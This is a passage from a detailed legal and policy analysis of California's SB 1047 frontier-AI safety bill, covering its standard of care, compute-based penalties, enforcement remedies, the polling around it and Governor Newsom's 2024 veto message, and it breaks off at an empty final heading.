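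Even on the milder reading, the ban added to the duty of care. In the earlier example, a model passes the best available test but still has a 5 percent chance of a dangerous ability. Its developer has met its duty to test by testing carefully, but it knows that this chance remains. If that made the risk of a critical harm unreasonable, the developer could not release the model, however good its procedures were. The ban therefore preserved much of what reasonable assurance had required, at least at the point of release.

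Wiener narrowed the ban in August by changing "can cause" to "will cause". The July wording concerned what the model was able to do, while the new wording also covered how likely the harm was. For example, if there was a 5 percent chance that the model had the ability to cause the harm, and a 1 in 50 chance that somebody would then use it successfully, the overall risk was 1 in 1,000. Under the enrolled bill, a developer with strong safeguards could have relied more on the low chance of successful misuse.

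In another respect, the ban became wider. The July text prohibited commercial or public use of a dangerous model, but the enrolled bill prohibited any use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A company could no longer have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only internally, for example to write its own software.

### Whether the change weakened the bill

Supporters mostly presented reasonable care as a duty that developers already had. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that developers can already be liable for carelessness under ordinary tort law, and describes the bill as providing more clarity. Zvi Mowshowitz called reasonable care the default standard in common law and stressed that nobody would have to "prove" anything. The bill allowed lawsuits against a company whose lack of reasonable precautions led to a catastrophe, but computer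 scientist Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* presumes that such lawsuits were already possible. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan took a similar view.

Opponents saw little improvement. In a letter of 23 August, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry coalition conceded that the amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of training, but maintained that the bill still imposed "untenable liability risks" and made developers liable for "any potential harm" from models that others built on theirs (CCIA, 2024). That description was wrong, because under the enrolled bill a developer that had taken reasonable care and had not released a model with an unreasonable risk would have met the main safety standards, whatever others did with the model.

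The supporters were right about the standard of care but understated how much else the bill imposed. It required developers to write a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and hire an auditor, none of which negligence law requires. Section 22603(c) also prohibited the release of risky models in advance, which negligence law does not do.

The bill would also have settled whether developers must protect strangers from criminals who use their models, which negligence law leaves open. California courts do not usually require a person to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless that person has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, or helped create the danger. A developer could argue that it owes no duty to people whom a hacker harms with its model. The victims would reply that the developer created the danger by releasing the model. A developer sued by the state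 under SB 1047 could not have argued that it had no duty, because the bill expressly required developers to take care that their models did not materially enable critical harms.

Replacing reasonable assurance with reasonable care weakened the bill, but less than removing most penalties before harm did. The state would have had to prove what a careful developer would have done, instead of pointing to a gap in the developer's evidence. This difference would have mattered most when the whole industry's tests were inadequate, as House Science Committee Democrats said they were in 2024. But judges would have had a familiar standard and many past cases to work from, instead of a definition that set no minimum. The ban on dangerous releases partly made up for the weaker standard.

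Some legal scholars thought even the stronger drafts did not go far enough. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, called the bill an important first step but argued that creators of frontier models should be *strictly liable* for the harm those models cause, however careful they had been. The advantage of strict liability is clearest when the main danger is releasing a model that nobody knows how to test properly. In a negligence case, the victim usually has to name a precaution that the company should have taken, and for such a model there may not have been one. In the water example, the enrolled bill would probably have left the cities to bear the $700 million loss if no careful developer could have anticipated the attack.

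## What the Attorney General could have won under the final bill

Under section 22606 of the enrolled bill, the Attorney General could have sued over any violation and sought civil penalties, an injunction, a declaration, damages, punitive damages, legal fees and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The Attorney General could have won several of these in a single lawsuit.

Now suppose the company whose model attackers used against several cities' water utilities was careless. An employee proposed testing whether copies of the model could work together, and a manager refused to spend $200,000 on the test. The attack caused $700 million of damage, and one resident died after drinking contaminated water. The company had used $1 billion of computing power to train the model.

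### The violation and the harm

The state would first have had to prove that the company broke one of the bill's rules. The state's best argument would have been that the company failed to take reasonable care in its testing, and the rejected proposal would have been strong evidence of that. The bill required only proof of a violation for an injunction, although a judge would also have looked for a threat of irreparable injury.

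After the August amendments, the Attorney General could have won a civil penalty for a violation of the safety duties only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent danger. The Attorney General would therefore have had to show that the $200,000 test would probably have exposed the danger, and that the company would then have withheld the model or restricted its use. The company might have replied that the attackers used a method the test would have missed.

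The harm could be far smaller than a critical harm. If engineers had stopped the attack after it wrecked a single pump worth $40,000, the maximum penalty would have been the same. Several published summaries overstated the harm required. Acheson, Chou and Epstein, in *California Passes Leading AI Safety Bill, Awaits Governor Approval*, wrote that penalties applied to "significant property damage", but the clause did not require the damage to be significant. Brookings and the short summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's guide tied enforcement to critical harms. The law firm Pillsbury (2024), by contrast, left out the harm condition.

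But the developer's main safety duties concerned only critical harms, so many injuries would have fallen outside the bill. If a covered model recommended a fatal dose of a drug to one patient, its developer might have been careless without necessarily neglecting weapons, cyberattacks or the other risks the bill listed. The Attorney General would have needed to show that the developer had broken a rule and that the violation caused the death. Even a developer with no safety protocol could have argued that a protocol about mass casualties would not have covered drug doses.

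### The compute-based penalty

The enrolled bill kept the penalty formula from the summer drafts. The penalty for a first violation could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average cloud prices at the time of training. For any later violation, it could be up to 30 percent of that cost.

| Cost of training compute | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation | The two maximums as shares of $500 million |
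|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | 2% and 6% |
| $490 million (estimate for Grok 4) | $49 million | $147 million | 10% and 29% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | 20% and 60% |

The middle row uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025. Epoch estimated that the training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and priced those hours at the going rental rate of about $2 each, which is close to the bill's method. A second calculation, based on chip wear and electricity costs, gave the same total. The number of hours is uncertain because it depends largely on vague public statements by xAI.

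A $1 billion training run was hypothetical in 2024 but is now close. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programs for the 2026 generation of frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and gives projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

The last column compares the penalties with $500 million in damage, the bill's monetary threshold for a critical harm. Even for a $1 billion model, a first penalty would have been at most a fifth of that. The state could also have sought damages, so the penalty did not need to cover the loss. The penalty would have mattered most when the damage was small, or when a company had created an imminent danger but nobody was hurt, because damages would then have been low or zero.

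The same formula would have produced penalties that varied widely as a share of company revenue. According to Voronoi, which used Epoch's figures, xAI was earning about $500 million a year in 2025, so a $49 million penalty would have cost it about five weeks of revenue. Anthropic reported revenue at an annual rate of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), or $100 million about every 11 hours. OpenAI's annual rate was over $40 billion in August, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), so a penalty of that size would have cost it less than a day's revenue.

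These companies' heavy spending reduces their profit, but the penalty looks modest even next to that spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Like the July draft, the final bill left it to the courts to decide what counted as a separate violation, so the totals could have been much higher. In the water case, the Attorney General might have counted the careless test, the missing safeguards and the dangerous release as three violations. The maximum would have been 10 percent of $1 billion for the first and 30 percent for each of the other two, or $700 million. The company would have answered that all three were one violation, or that a "subsequent" violation meant one that came after a court had already penalized the first. Either side could have been right, and with so much money at stake,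 the loser would certainly have appealed.

It is also unclear how a court would have calculated the maximum penalty for a fine-tuned model. A company that spent $30 million fine-tuning somebody else's $100 million model could have become the developer of a new covered model. The maximum for a first violation would have been $3 million if the court counted only the cost of the computing power used for fine-tuning, or $13 million if it also counted the original training.

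These sums are all maximums, and the legislature gave judges no list of factors for choosing a lower amount. Under California's unfair competition law, by comparison, courts must consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was willful, and what the defendant can afford. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would have partly filled this gap in SB 1047, because courts applying it compare the penalty with the harm and the defendant's culpability. A judge would have been unlikely to impose a $100 million penalty for one broken pump unless the company had nearly caused far greater harm.

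### Whether computing costs were the right measure

A penalty based on computing power grows with the model. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) defends the formula, arguing that it keeps penalties in line with a system's scale and potential impact. A fixed penalty that hurts a company training a $100 million model may be trivial to one training a $3 billion model. SB 53, Wiener's 2025 law, set a fixed limit of $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

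The formula would also have been hard to evade. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz was otherwise gloomy about the June amendments, but he welcomed the use of market prices as protection against "Hollywood Accounting", the practice film studios are known for of arranging their books so that hit films show no profit. A developer with its own data center could not have reduced the penalty by recording a low internal price for its chips. It could still have disputed how much computing power it used, but the state could have checked that against its electricity use and chip purchases.

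Weil objected to basing penalties on training cost. He accepted that it is easy to calculate and gives some idea of how large an incentive a developer needs, but he thought penalties should follow the risk a model creates, which may be only weakly related to what it cost to train. For example, if two models each took $200 million of computing power, a company selling supervised access to a coding assistant would have faced the same maximum penalty as one publishing the weights of a model with expert knowledge of viruses.

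Weil's alternative would have been harder to apply. There is no agreed way to put a dollar figure on a model's risk, so the two sides' experts could have spent years arguing over one, and a company could not have known its exposure in advance. A reasonable compromise would have been to cap penalties based on computing costs and set each penalty under the cap according to the risk. The bill included the cap but did not tell judges to consider the risk.

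As computing gets cheaper, a developer can train an equally dangerous model for less, so the maximum penalty shrinks. The decline had a limit because the bill used the same market prices to determine which models it covered. Apart from fine-tuned models, it covered only those that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation always exceeded $10 million. A developer whose model fell below the $100 million threshold faced no penalty under the bill's safety rules, however capable the model was. Mowshowitz worried more about this loss of coverage than about the smaller penalty, and expected the price of 10^26 operations to drop below $100 million in 2024.

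Leading companies' spending on training has so far risen faster than computing prices have fallen. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has been growing by a factor of 3.5 each year, so the largest possible penalties would have grown too. Cheaper computing would instead have benefited the companies behind them, which can reproduce a leader's results at a fraction of the original cost.

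The formula also counted only the computing power "used to train the covered model", which probably excluded failed experiments and earlier prototypes, and so most of what developers spend on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of models it released. A penalty of 10 percent of the cost of all those final runs would have equaled about 1 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing that year.

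### Smaller penalties for cloud operators, auditors and employers

Operators of large computing clusters would have faced much lower limits: $50,000 for a first violation of the customer-checking rules, $100,000 for each later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. The state would not have needed to show harm. The penalties would have been tiny for a business renting out enough machines to train a covered model. On a $100 million contract, a first penalty would have been at most 0.05 percent of the price, and reaching the overall cap would have taken about a hundred related violations. Mowshowitz worried that operators might accept the fine as a cost of doing business. An injunction would have been the more serious threat to an operator that kept ignoring the rules.

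The same limits applied to auditors, in a clause that appears to contain a wrong cross-reference. It set a penalty for auditors who violated "paragraph (6)" of the audit rules, but that paragraph required the developer to publish the audit report. The clause seems to have been meant to cite paragraph (7), which forbade auditors to knowingly make material misrepresentations. The error would probably have changed little, because the clause also covered auditors who broke any other audit rule intentionally or with reckless disregard, and a knowing misrepresentation is intentional.

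That clause was also flawed because it attached the $50,000 limit to a first violation of section 22604, which covers only computing clusters. Read literally, it set no amount for an auditor's first violation. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives $50,000 for auditors as well, and a court would most likely have read the clause that way.

The summary also gives $50,000 as the fine for retaliating against whistleblowers. The enrolled bill instead used the penalty in California's Labor Code, which at the time was up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. For a company that can train a covered model, bad publicity from such a case would have been a bigger deterrent than the penalty.

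### Injunctions and declarations

In the water case, the Attorney General could have asked a court to take the model offline until the company had tested groups of copies, or to limit how many copies one customer could run.

A declaration is a court's ruling on what the law requires, without an order to act. This remedy attracted almost no attention in 2024, but it might have been useful to the state before any harm occurred. The Attorney General would have had to show a genuine dispute with a developer, but not a threat of irreparable injury. If a company insisted that its two-page protocol met the bill's requirements, a judge could have declared that it did not. The company would have paid no penalty, but it could hardly have kept claiming compliance in its annual statement, and a court in any later case would have treated its continued refusal to comply as deliberate.

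### Damages and who would have received them

Like the July draft, the enrolled bill did not specify who would receive the "monetary damages" the Attorney General recovered. It did require the Attorney General to deposit penalties in the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund, which supports the office's own work.

The state could certainly have claimed its own losses, such as the cost of emergency crews. It probably could have sought compensation for other people too. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the final clause as a way "to redress harms caused by violations". But if the legislature intended this, it left out the usual rules for such claims. California's antitrust law, which lets the Attorney General sue for money on behalf of residents, requires notice to the people concerned, lets them opt out and sue for themselves, and prevents a defendant from having to pay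 twice for the same injury. Without these rules, a judge handling the water case would have had to work out how the state's claim fitted with the cities' own lawsuits.

The type of loss would have been just as contentious. Many restaurants and factories would have closed for lack of clean water without suffering physical damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles could not recover such purely financial losses by suing for negligence. The Attorney General might have argued that a statute providing for "monetary damages" had no such limit. If the argument had succeeded, the state could have recovered a large part of the losses that private plaintiffs could not.

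*Punitive damages* would have required more than carelessness. Under section 3294 of the Civil Code, which the bill cited, the plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. Malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for others' safety. For a corporation, a senior decision-maker must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. A junior manager's refusal to fund one test might not have been enough. The state's case would have been much stronger if the chief technology officer had read the employee's warning and then signed a statement of compliance that left it out.

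Weil wanted courts to impose heavy punitive damages in smaller cases that revealed the danger of a catastrophe, based on the uninsurable risk the company had taken. The legislature never added such a formula, and courts would have resisted it because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than about nine times the actual damages will rarely be constitutional. For the $40,000 pump, nine times the damage is $360,000, a small fraction of the $700 million that might have been lost. The compute-based penalty, capped at $100 million for that model, was therefore the bill's main financial sanction for a near miss.

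The Attorney General could also have recovered legal fees and costs, but the bill did not give the same right to a developer that won. These expenses would have been minor for a large company, but recovering them could have determined whether the state could afford a case, since the trial would have needed expensive technical experts.

### Contract waivers

AI companies usually limit their liability in their terms of service. They may also require business customers to reimburse them for claims from the customer's use of a model. The enrolled bill kept the July rule against using such terms to waive or shift liability for a violation. The rule expressly covered contracts of adhesion, which are standard forms that a customer can only accept or refuse.

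Without it, a small software firm that built a product on the model might have been held liable, even though it had no influence over how the developer tested the model and could not have paid.

The rule applied only to liability "arising from a violation of this chapter". A customer that had agreed to limit its ordinary negligence claims could not have used SB 1047 to escape that agreement unless the developer had also broken the bill's rules. People who had signed no contract, such as the cities' residents, did not need the protection. Developers could still have bought insurance, because an insurer takes on liability in exchange for a premium rather than access to a model. But California does not allow insurance against punitive damages.

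### Corporate structures

The rule on affiliated companies was meant to stop a parent company from using a subsidiary with no assets to avoid liability. The law normally treats the two as separate legal persons, and courts are reluctant to make exceptions.

SB 1047 would have required a judge to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable, as far as other law allowed. This rule would have applied only if the companies had "purposely and unreasonably" arranged their structure to limit liability and that structure would have frustrated the state's recovery. Pillsbury mentioned the joint liability but neither condition, which made the rule sound automatic.

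Most of the disputes would have been about the purpose condition. An email proposing a new subsidiary "to keep the training risk away from the parent" would have proved the purpose, but few lawyers would write one. A parent that had created the subsidiary years earlier for tax reasons would have had a good defense, and the state would have had to rely on the ordinary exceptions. The bill also did not define "affiliated", and it is doubtful whether the word covered a technology company that owned a minority stake in a developer and supplied its computers, an arrangement already common in 2024.

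Where no affiliate could pay either, compulsory liability insurance might have helped. Weil proposed requiring more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. He argued that this would make more money available to victims, and that a reckless developer would first have to persuade a cautious insurer to sell it an affordable policy. He acknowledged that there was a limit to how much insurers could cover.

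### Suits by anyone else

Wiener said that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. That was almost true of the enrolled version, but an employee who suffered retaliation for whistleblowing could also ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction.

Sections 22606 and 22608 each had a clause preserving the claims that people injured by a model had under other law. Mowshowitz read the clause in section 22606 to mean that the people a developer harms "still get to sue". He thought the bill relied on its transparency rules to make those private lawsuits easier.

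The family of the resident who died could therefore have sued the company for negligence and relied on California's presumption that a defendant who broke a safety statute was careless, known as *negligence per se*. Under section 669 of the Evidence Code, the presumption applies only if the violation caused a death or injury of the kind the statute was designed to prevent and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect.

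The family could have made a good case that the bill was meant to prevent such a death and protect such a victim, since an attack on several cities' water is close to what the legislature feared most. If the attackers had hit only one building and killed one person, the company could have argued that the bill was about mass casualties and huge losses, not isolated deaths. The Attorney General would have faced that objection less directly, because a single death was sufficient harm under the penalty clause.

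The presumption would often have added little even when it applied, because the family would already have had to prove carelessness to show that the company violated its duty of reasonable care under SB 1047. It would have been more useful for definite rules, such as the requirement to have a written protocol, but the family would still have had to show that the lack of a protocol led to the death. The company could also have rebutted the presumption by proving that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

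The presumption also does not clearly settle whether a developer must protect strangers from criminals. California courts generally treat it as a way to prove that a defendant breached a duty, not as a source of the duty. The family could have pointed to SB 1047 as a sign of what the public expected of developers, but a judge would still have had to decide the question under ordinary negligence law.

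Some critics doubt that negligence law is suited to frontier AI at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that tort liability is weakest when used to govern the development of such models. It says SB 1047 and similar proposals would leave judges and juries to define how much care developers must take to prevent misuse by their customers. That is a fair description of the family's suit, but it is less accurate for a suit by the state, which could also rely on the bill's specific requirements for protocols, records and audits. The bill's defeat did not remove the problem, because juries can still be asked to decide such cases under existing law. In a 2025 analysis of a bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had caused the harm autonomously, California Senate Judiciary Committee staff noted concerns that the ordinary liability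 rules might not work well for AI.

California's unfair competition law offered another way to sue. It allows suits over any "unlawful" business practice, and courts let plaintiffs base them on violations of other statutes, including many that give private parties no right to sue. District attorneys and some city attorneys can sue for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can seek an injunction or the return of money the defendant took from them, but not damages.

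California's consumer privacy law, which Wiener had cited as a model for SB 1047's reach outside the state, expressly prevents people from using it as the basis for a private claim under any other law. The legislature could have included the same bar in SB 1047 but did not. A business customer that had paid for an AI model because of a safety protocol the developer never followed might therefore have sued to get its money back without waiting for the Attorney General.

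## The veto and what it said about liability

The legislature presented SB 1047 to Governor Newsom on 9 September 2024, according to LegiScan, and he had until the end of the month to decide. Opponents had complained about liability all summer, and several repeated the complaint in letters asking him to veto the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September and gave reasons other than liability.

### The letter from eight members of Congress

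On 15 August, before the bill had passed, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organized the letter. Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa also signed it. The eight acknowledged that members of Congress rarely take sides on a state bill, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, published her own statement against the bill the next day.

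Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes the main arguments. The members wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They thought the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers and largely ignored deepfakes and disinformation. Their only argument about responsibility was that developers cannot fully control how people use their products and can hardly certify outcomes without intruding on users' privacy.

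No draft of the bill had required complete control. The complaint about certification was fairer, but amendments announced the same day replaced the certification with an unsworn statement of compliance.

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on 19 August, this time to the Speaker of the Assembly, to say the amendments had not changed their minds. House Science Committee Democrats published the letter. The two members supported the bill's whistleblower protections, public reporting and plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. They argued that the government should control the physical tools needed to make weapons, and that a California law could not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous open model online.

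Controls on laboratory equipment would do nothing about cyberattacks, which were also among the bill's critical harms. The argument about other states depended on the bill covering only developers in California, but the bill's definition of a developer had no such limit. The letter itself did not mention the Attorney General or penalties.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the eight members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*. He pointed out that members who disliked a state law could pass a federal law to override it, and that Congress had not managed to.

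The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for a financial explanation in The American Prospect. He examined the 20 largest career contributors to each of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, who represent parts of Silicon Valley. Leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees had given the three more than $2.7 million, and software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. Together, these donations made up nearly half the money from the three politicians' top contributors. The figures show close ties to the industry, but politicians from Silicon Valley would have raised a lot of money there, and heard its arguments, whatever they thought of SB 1047.

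### The two sides in September

Trade groups wrote to Newsom as soon as the bill had passed. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, objected on 30 August that developers' liability would remain uncertain. A week later CalChamber (2024) complained of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". "Regardless of culpability" was wrong, because the Attorney General had to prove that a developer had broken a rule, and the main safety rules asked for reasonable care. A broader coalition had written on 27 August that the bill's basic fault was regulating the development of models, and that no amendment could fix this. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) reproduces that letter.

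Google, Meta, OpenAI and Mozilla also opposed the bill. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that a developer could run the proper tests and still be liable if someone else modified its model and caused harm. He compared this to a rule against producing raw materials that could be used to make something dangerous. Under the enrolled bill, proper testing would have been a strong defense, though not a complete one.

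The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times, and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, endorsed the bill in the last week of August. More than 125 actors, directors and others in entertainment signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reports. Anthropic leaned toward the bill but had not asked Newsom to sign it.

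Both sides lobbied, but the opponents had more money and better connections to the governor. According to The American Prospect, Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom.

At Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, Newsom said the bill had "created its own weather system" and that he wanted rules that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". He worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. An *Open Letter* from the bill's opponents had also warned of a chilling effect, on investment and small businesses. He also spoke of keeping California's "dominance" while feeling responsible for the more extreme concerns about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times'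 *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). In an interview that month, he described SB 1047 as one of those bills where the decision depends on how persuasive the last caller was.

### What the polls asked

Each side told Newsom that voters agreed with it. The bill's sponsors cited a May poll, commissioned by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, that found 77 percent support among likely California voters. CalChamber promoted an August poll that found 28 percent support. The wording of the questions explains much of the difference.

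*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported the results CalChamber used. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, surveyed 1,005 likely voters online. Before asking about SB 1047, it told them that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The question about the bill then gave several arguments against it and none in favor.

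The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, ran several polls. In July, the question in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) included arguments from both sides but described the bill favorably. AIPI's *Poll* from early August found 65 percent in favor of the bill and 25 percent against, and another later that month found 70 percent in favor.

After critics attacked those polls, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the answers of 1,018 likely voters surveyed online.

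| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, 9–12 August | AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the question described enforcement | Liability if a model causes catastrophic harm and its developer did not take appropriate precautions | Small startups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not following officials' orders | The Attorney General could bring civil actions for violations |
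| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

The July question made the bill sound narrower than it was, because that month's draft allowed penalties for violations that harmed nobody. Bold Decision's question was much further from the text. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Fines of that size were therefore possible, but few small startups could train such a model. The penalties were also for breaking the law's own rules, not for disobeying "state bureaucrats". Wiener called Bold Decision's question the most manipulative "push poll" question he had ever seen. A push poll is designed to change people's opinions rather than measure them. A CalChamber spokesperson told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill.

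The September poll is the best of these because a supporter and an opponent agreed on the question, and it described the Attorney General's role accurately. It still measured first impressions of a complicated bill that many respondents had probably never read about. The answers on federal and state action show how much the wording mattered. When Bold Decision asked which level of government was best placed to set AI safety policy, voters chose the federal level by 51 percent to 25. When AIPI and Ball asked whether California should lead if Congress did not act, 47 percent said yes and 34 percent wanted to leave AI to the federal government. None of the three questions about the bill covered what standard of care developers should meet or whether the state should have to wait for harm before seeking a penalty.

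### Newsom's objection to thresholds based on size and cost

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the main question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by their actual risks. SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

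Newsom was right about the bill's coverage. Under the California Legislature's final text, the Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, taking into account how much computing power had gone into models known to be dangerous. But the agency could not have changed the separate $100 million minimum, so these resets would not have answered his objection.

The agency could have raised the computing threshold to remove models from the bill, but it could hardly have added small ones by lowering it, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train to be covered. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a run of 10^25 costs about $10 million. A model trained with 10^25 operations would therefore have stayed exempt even if the agency had learned that such models were dangerous and lowered the threshold to that level. Cheaper computing would have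 made the problem worse. Once prices had halved, $100 million would have bought 2 × 10^26 operations, and every smaller run would have been exempt whatever threshold the agency chose.

The legislature could have addressed Newsom's concern about specialized models without abandoning thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A similar rule in SB 1047 would have reached some of the models that worried Newsom. Only one provision of the enrolled bill helped with them directly. It allowed an employee of a covered developer to report a dangerous model to the state even if that model was too small for the bill to cover.

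Newsom's argument that the bill could create a false sense of security is weaker. Any law that deals with part of a problem could make people complacent about the rest, and he gave no evidence that this one would. The veto blocked the proposed safeguards for large models and did nothing about small ones. If the problem was that the bill covered only large models, the obvious remedy was a second bill for small ones.

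### His objection that the bill ignored how people use AI

Newsom also wrote that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Instead, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. For example, the bill would have covered a large model that answers routine customer questions but not a small model that helps run an electrical grid.

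The bill regulated models rather than uses because a developer that releases a general-purpose model does not know who will use it for ordinary purposes and who will use it to attack a water utility. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on particular uses cannot prevent a catastrophe, because criminals ignore them and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

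Newsom also overlooked how much the bill's duties depended on risk. Security measures had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", and the bill banned release only where the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. The developer had to test and safeguard the model, but not separately for every basic function.

Some duties, however, were the same for every covered model. A developer whose tests had found nothing dangerous would still have had to hire an auditor every year, file statements and maintain the ability to shut the model down. Until June, the bill would have exempted a developer from most of these duties if it showed that its model had no hazardous capability. The Assembly removed that exemption, which made Newsom's argument stronger than it would have been in the spring.

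A law based on uses would also have given duties to the hospital or utility that used an AI system, and might have left the company that trained the model with fewer. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, worried about this approach too. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he pointed to a California rule that already requires anyone seeking a state contract to document all their uses of generative AI, and he feared that such paperwork would spread across the economy.

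### His demand for evidence

Finally, Newsom argued that rules should be based on evidence. He refused to settle for a bill "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to have meant a study of how AI abilities were developing and where they were heading. He cited the US AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, as a better example.

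The bill relied on the same institute. It required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and it required the state's own guidance and audit rules to be consistent with that guidance. The computing thresholds had to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. The Board of Frontier Models' main job was to approve those thresholds, rules and guidance, though Newsom described it as a body to oversee the development of these models. He would have appointed five of its nine members.

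Newsom's criticism fits the original thresholds better. When Wiener chose 10^26 operations, no released model was that large, so the number was a guess about future models, and nobody could have shown by experiment that danger began there. But Newsom also agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. Before one happens, the best evidence available is the kind SB 1047 would have produced, including records of repeatable tests and reports of safety incidents, so by vetoing the bill he gave up a source of the information he wanted.

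In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur who had opposed the bill, praised Newsom's emphasis on evidence. Lofgren welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data. She also wanted the federal government to handle the issue, but Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

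### What the message left out

Newsom did not object in his veto message to the Attorney General's powers, the size of the penalties or the standard of reasonable care. He also did not mention damages, injunctions, audits or open-source models. His phrase "stringent standards" comes closest to a complaint about the developers' duties, but he was objecting to which systems the standards applied to.

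In his veto message, Newsom supported enforcement. He called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He did not define "bad actors". In debates about AI, the term usually means people who misuse the technology. If Newsom meant that, his position was close to that of CalChamber, which wanted the law to punish users. But he may have meant companies that behave recklessly, since his previous sentence says that safety protocols must be adopted, which is a job for developers.

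Newsom's remark about not waiting for a catastrophe is hard to reconcile with the idea that he found the bill too harsh. The August amendments had already removed most penalties for violations that caused no harm or imminent danger, though the bill still allowed injunctions before any harm occurred. Someone who wanted the state to act early had more reason to criticize those amendments than to veto the amended bill.

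Newsom's short veto message did not object to the liability provisions, but that does not show he approved of them, since a governor need not list every objection. His worry in September about a chilling effect on open source was at least partly about liability, because developers who publish model weights feared being held responsible for what strangers did with them. That worry may have influenced him, but he left it out of his official reasons, so the veto is poor evidence that he rejected lawsuits by the Attorney General or penalties based on computing costs.

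### Explanations for the veto

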